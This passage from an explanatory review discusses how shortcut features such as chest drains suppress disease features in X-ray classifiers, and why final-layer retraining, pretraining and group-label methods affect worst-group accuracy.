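If correcting one number per patient recovers an AUROC of 0.73 on misaligned cases, the network must have kept information about the lung. Final-layer retraining provides further evidence of this. Yet in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem, the shortcut suppresses the core feature so strongly that the network fails on almost every misaligned case.

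The most likely explanation for the difference is the share of misaligned cases. The theorem applies only when this share approaches zero, but it was 25% in the drain experiment and 5% in the effusion experiment. In the simulations with a larger share, the misaligned cases eventually counteracted the shortcut, and some neurons learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that deep feature reweighting works by finding these neurons and giving them more weight. Their simplified formula gives the core feature a growth rate of 0.28 when 5% of cases are misaligned, not far below the 0.41 for the drain split.

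Pretraining may also help. The theorem describes a network that starts with small random weights, but most of the networks in the bird experiments had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained encoder that had never seen the bird dataset, fitted only a final layer on balanced data and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Training the encoder on the bird images as well raised this to 92.9%. Much of the information the final layer needed was therefore in the encoder before it saw any bird images. Pretraining explains less for X-rays if the encoder has seen only everyday photographs, and in their experiments such encoders did improve with training on X-rays.

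A suppressed feature can also remain weakly present in the representation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that joined two pictures, one easy to classify and one hard, with the easy one matching the label in every training image. The networks misclassified every image in at least one group of test images where the two pictures were mismatched. A new final layer could still use the representation to classify the harder picture with high accuracy, except when the two pictures differed most in difficulty.

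Some evidence of partial suppression in medical images comes from Müller and Berens's effusion experiment. A simple classifier predicted effusion from the numbers meant to encode it with 68% accuracy after ERM and 80% after rebalancing with distance correlation. Their representation had only four numbers and their encoder was not pretrained, which may have made suppression more severe. The theory and the experiments are therefore compatible if a shortcut weakens the disease features in proportion to how rarely it fails. No experiment described here tests this directly by varying the share of misaligned X-rays and measuring how much information about the disease survives.

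### The need to name the cue

For most of these methods, someone must identify the shortcut and label it. Rebalancing and adversarial training need the label for the training images, final-layer retraining needs it for a small balanced set, and recalibration also needs it for every future patient. A developer using *RoentMod* has to decide which disease to add.

Some methods try to infer the groups instead. A common approach is to train one network, treat the images it gets wrong as probable misaligned cases, and give those images more weight when training a second network. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) applies a similar idea to the final layer, giving more weight to held-out images with a high loss. In medical data, an image can also have a high loss because its label is wrong or the disease is barely visible, so these methods may emphasise the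 wrong cases.

Le and colleagues note that methods without group labels improve worst-group accuracy but do less well than methods that use them. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all of the methods without group labels still use validation images with such labels to choose their settings. Without those labels, a developer may again end up keeping the version that relies most on the shortcut.

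*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* adds that the spurious feature is not evident in some problems. For example, a developer who balances the data for chest drains leaves in place any correlation with scanner noise or image processing that nobody has recorded.
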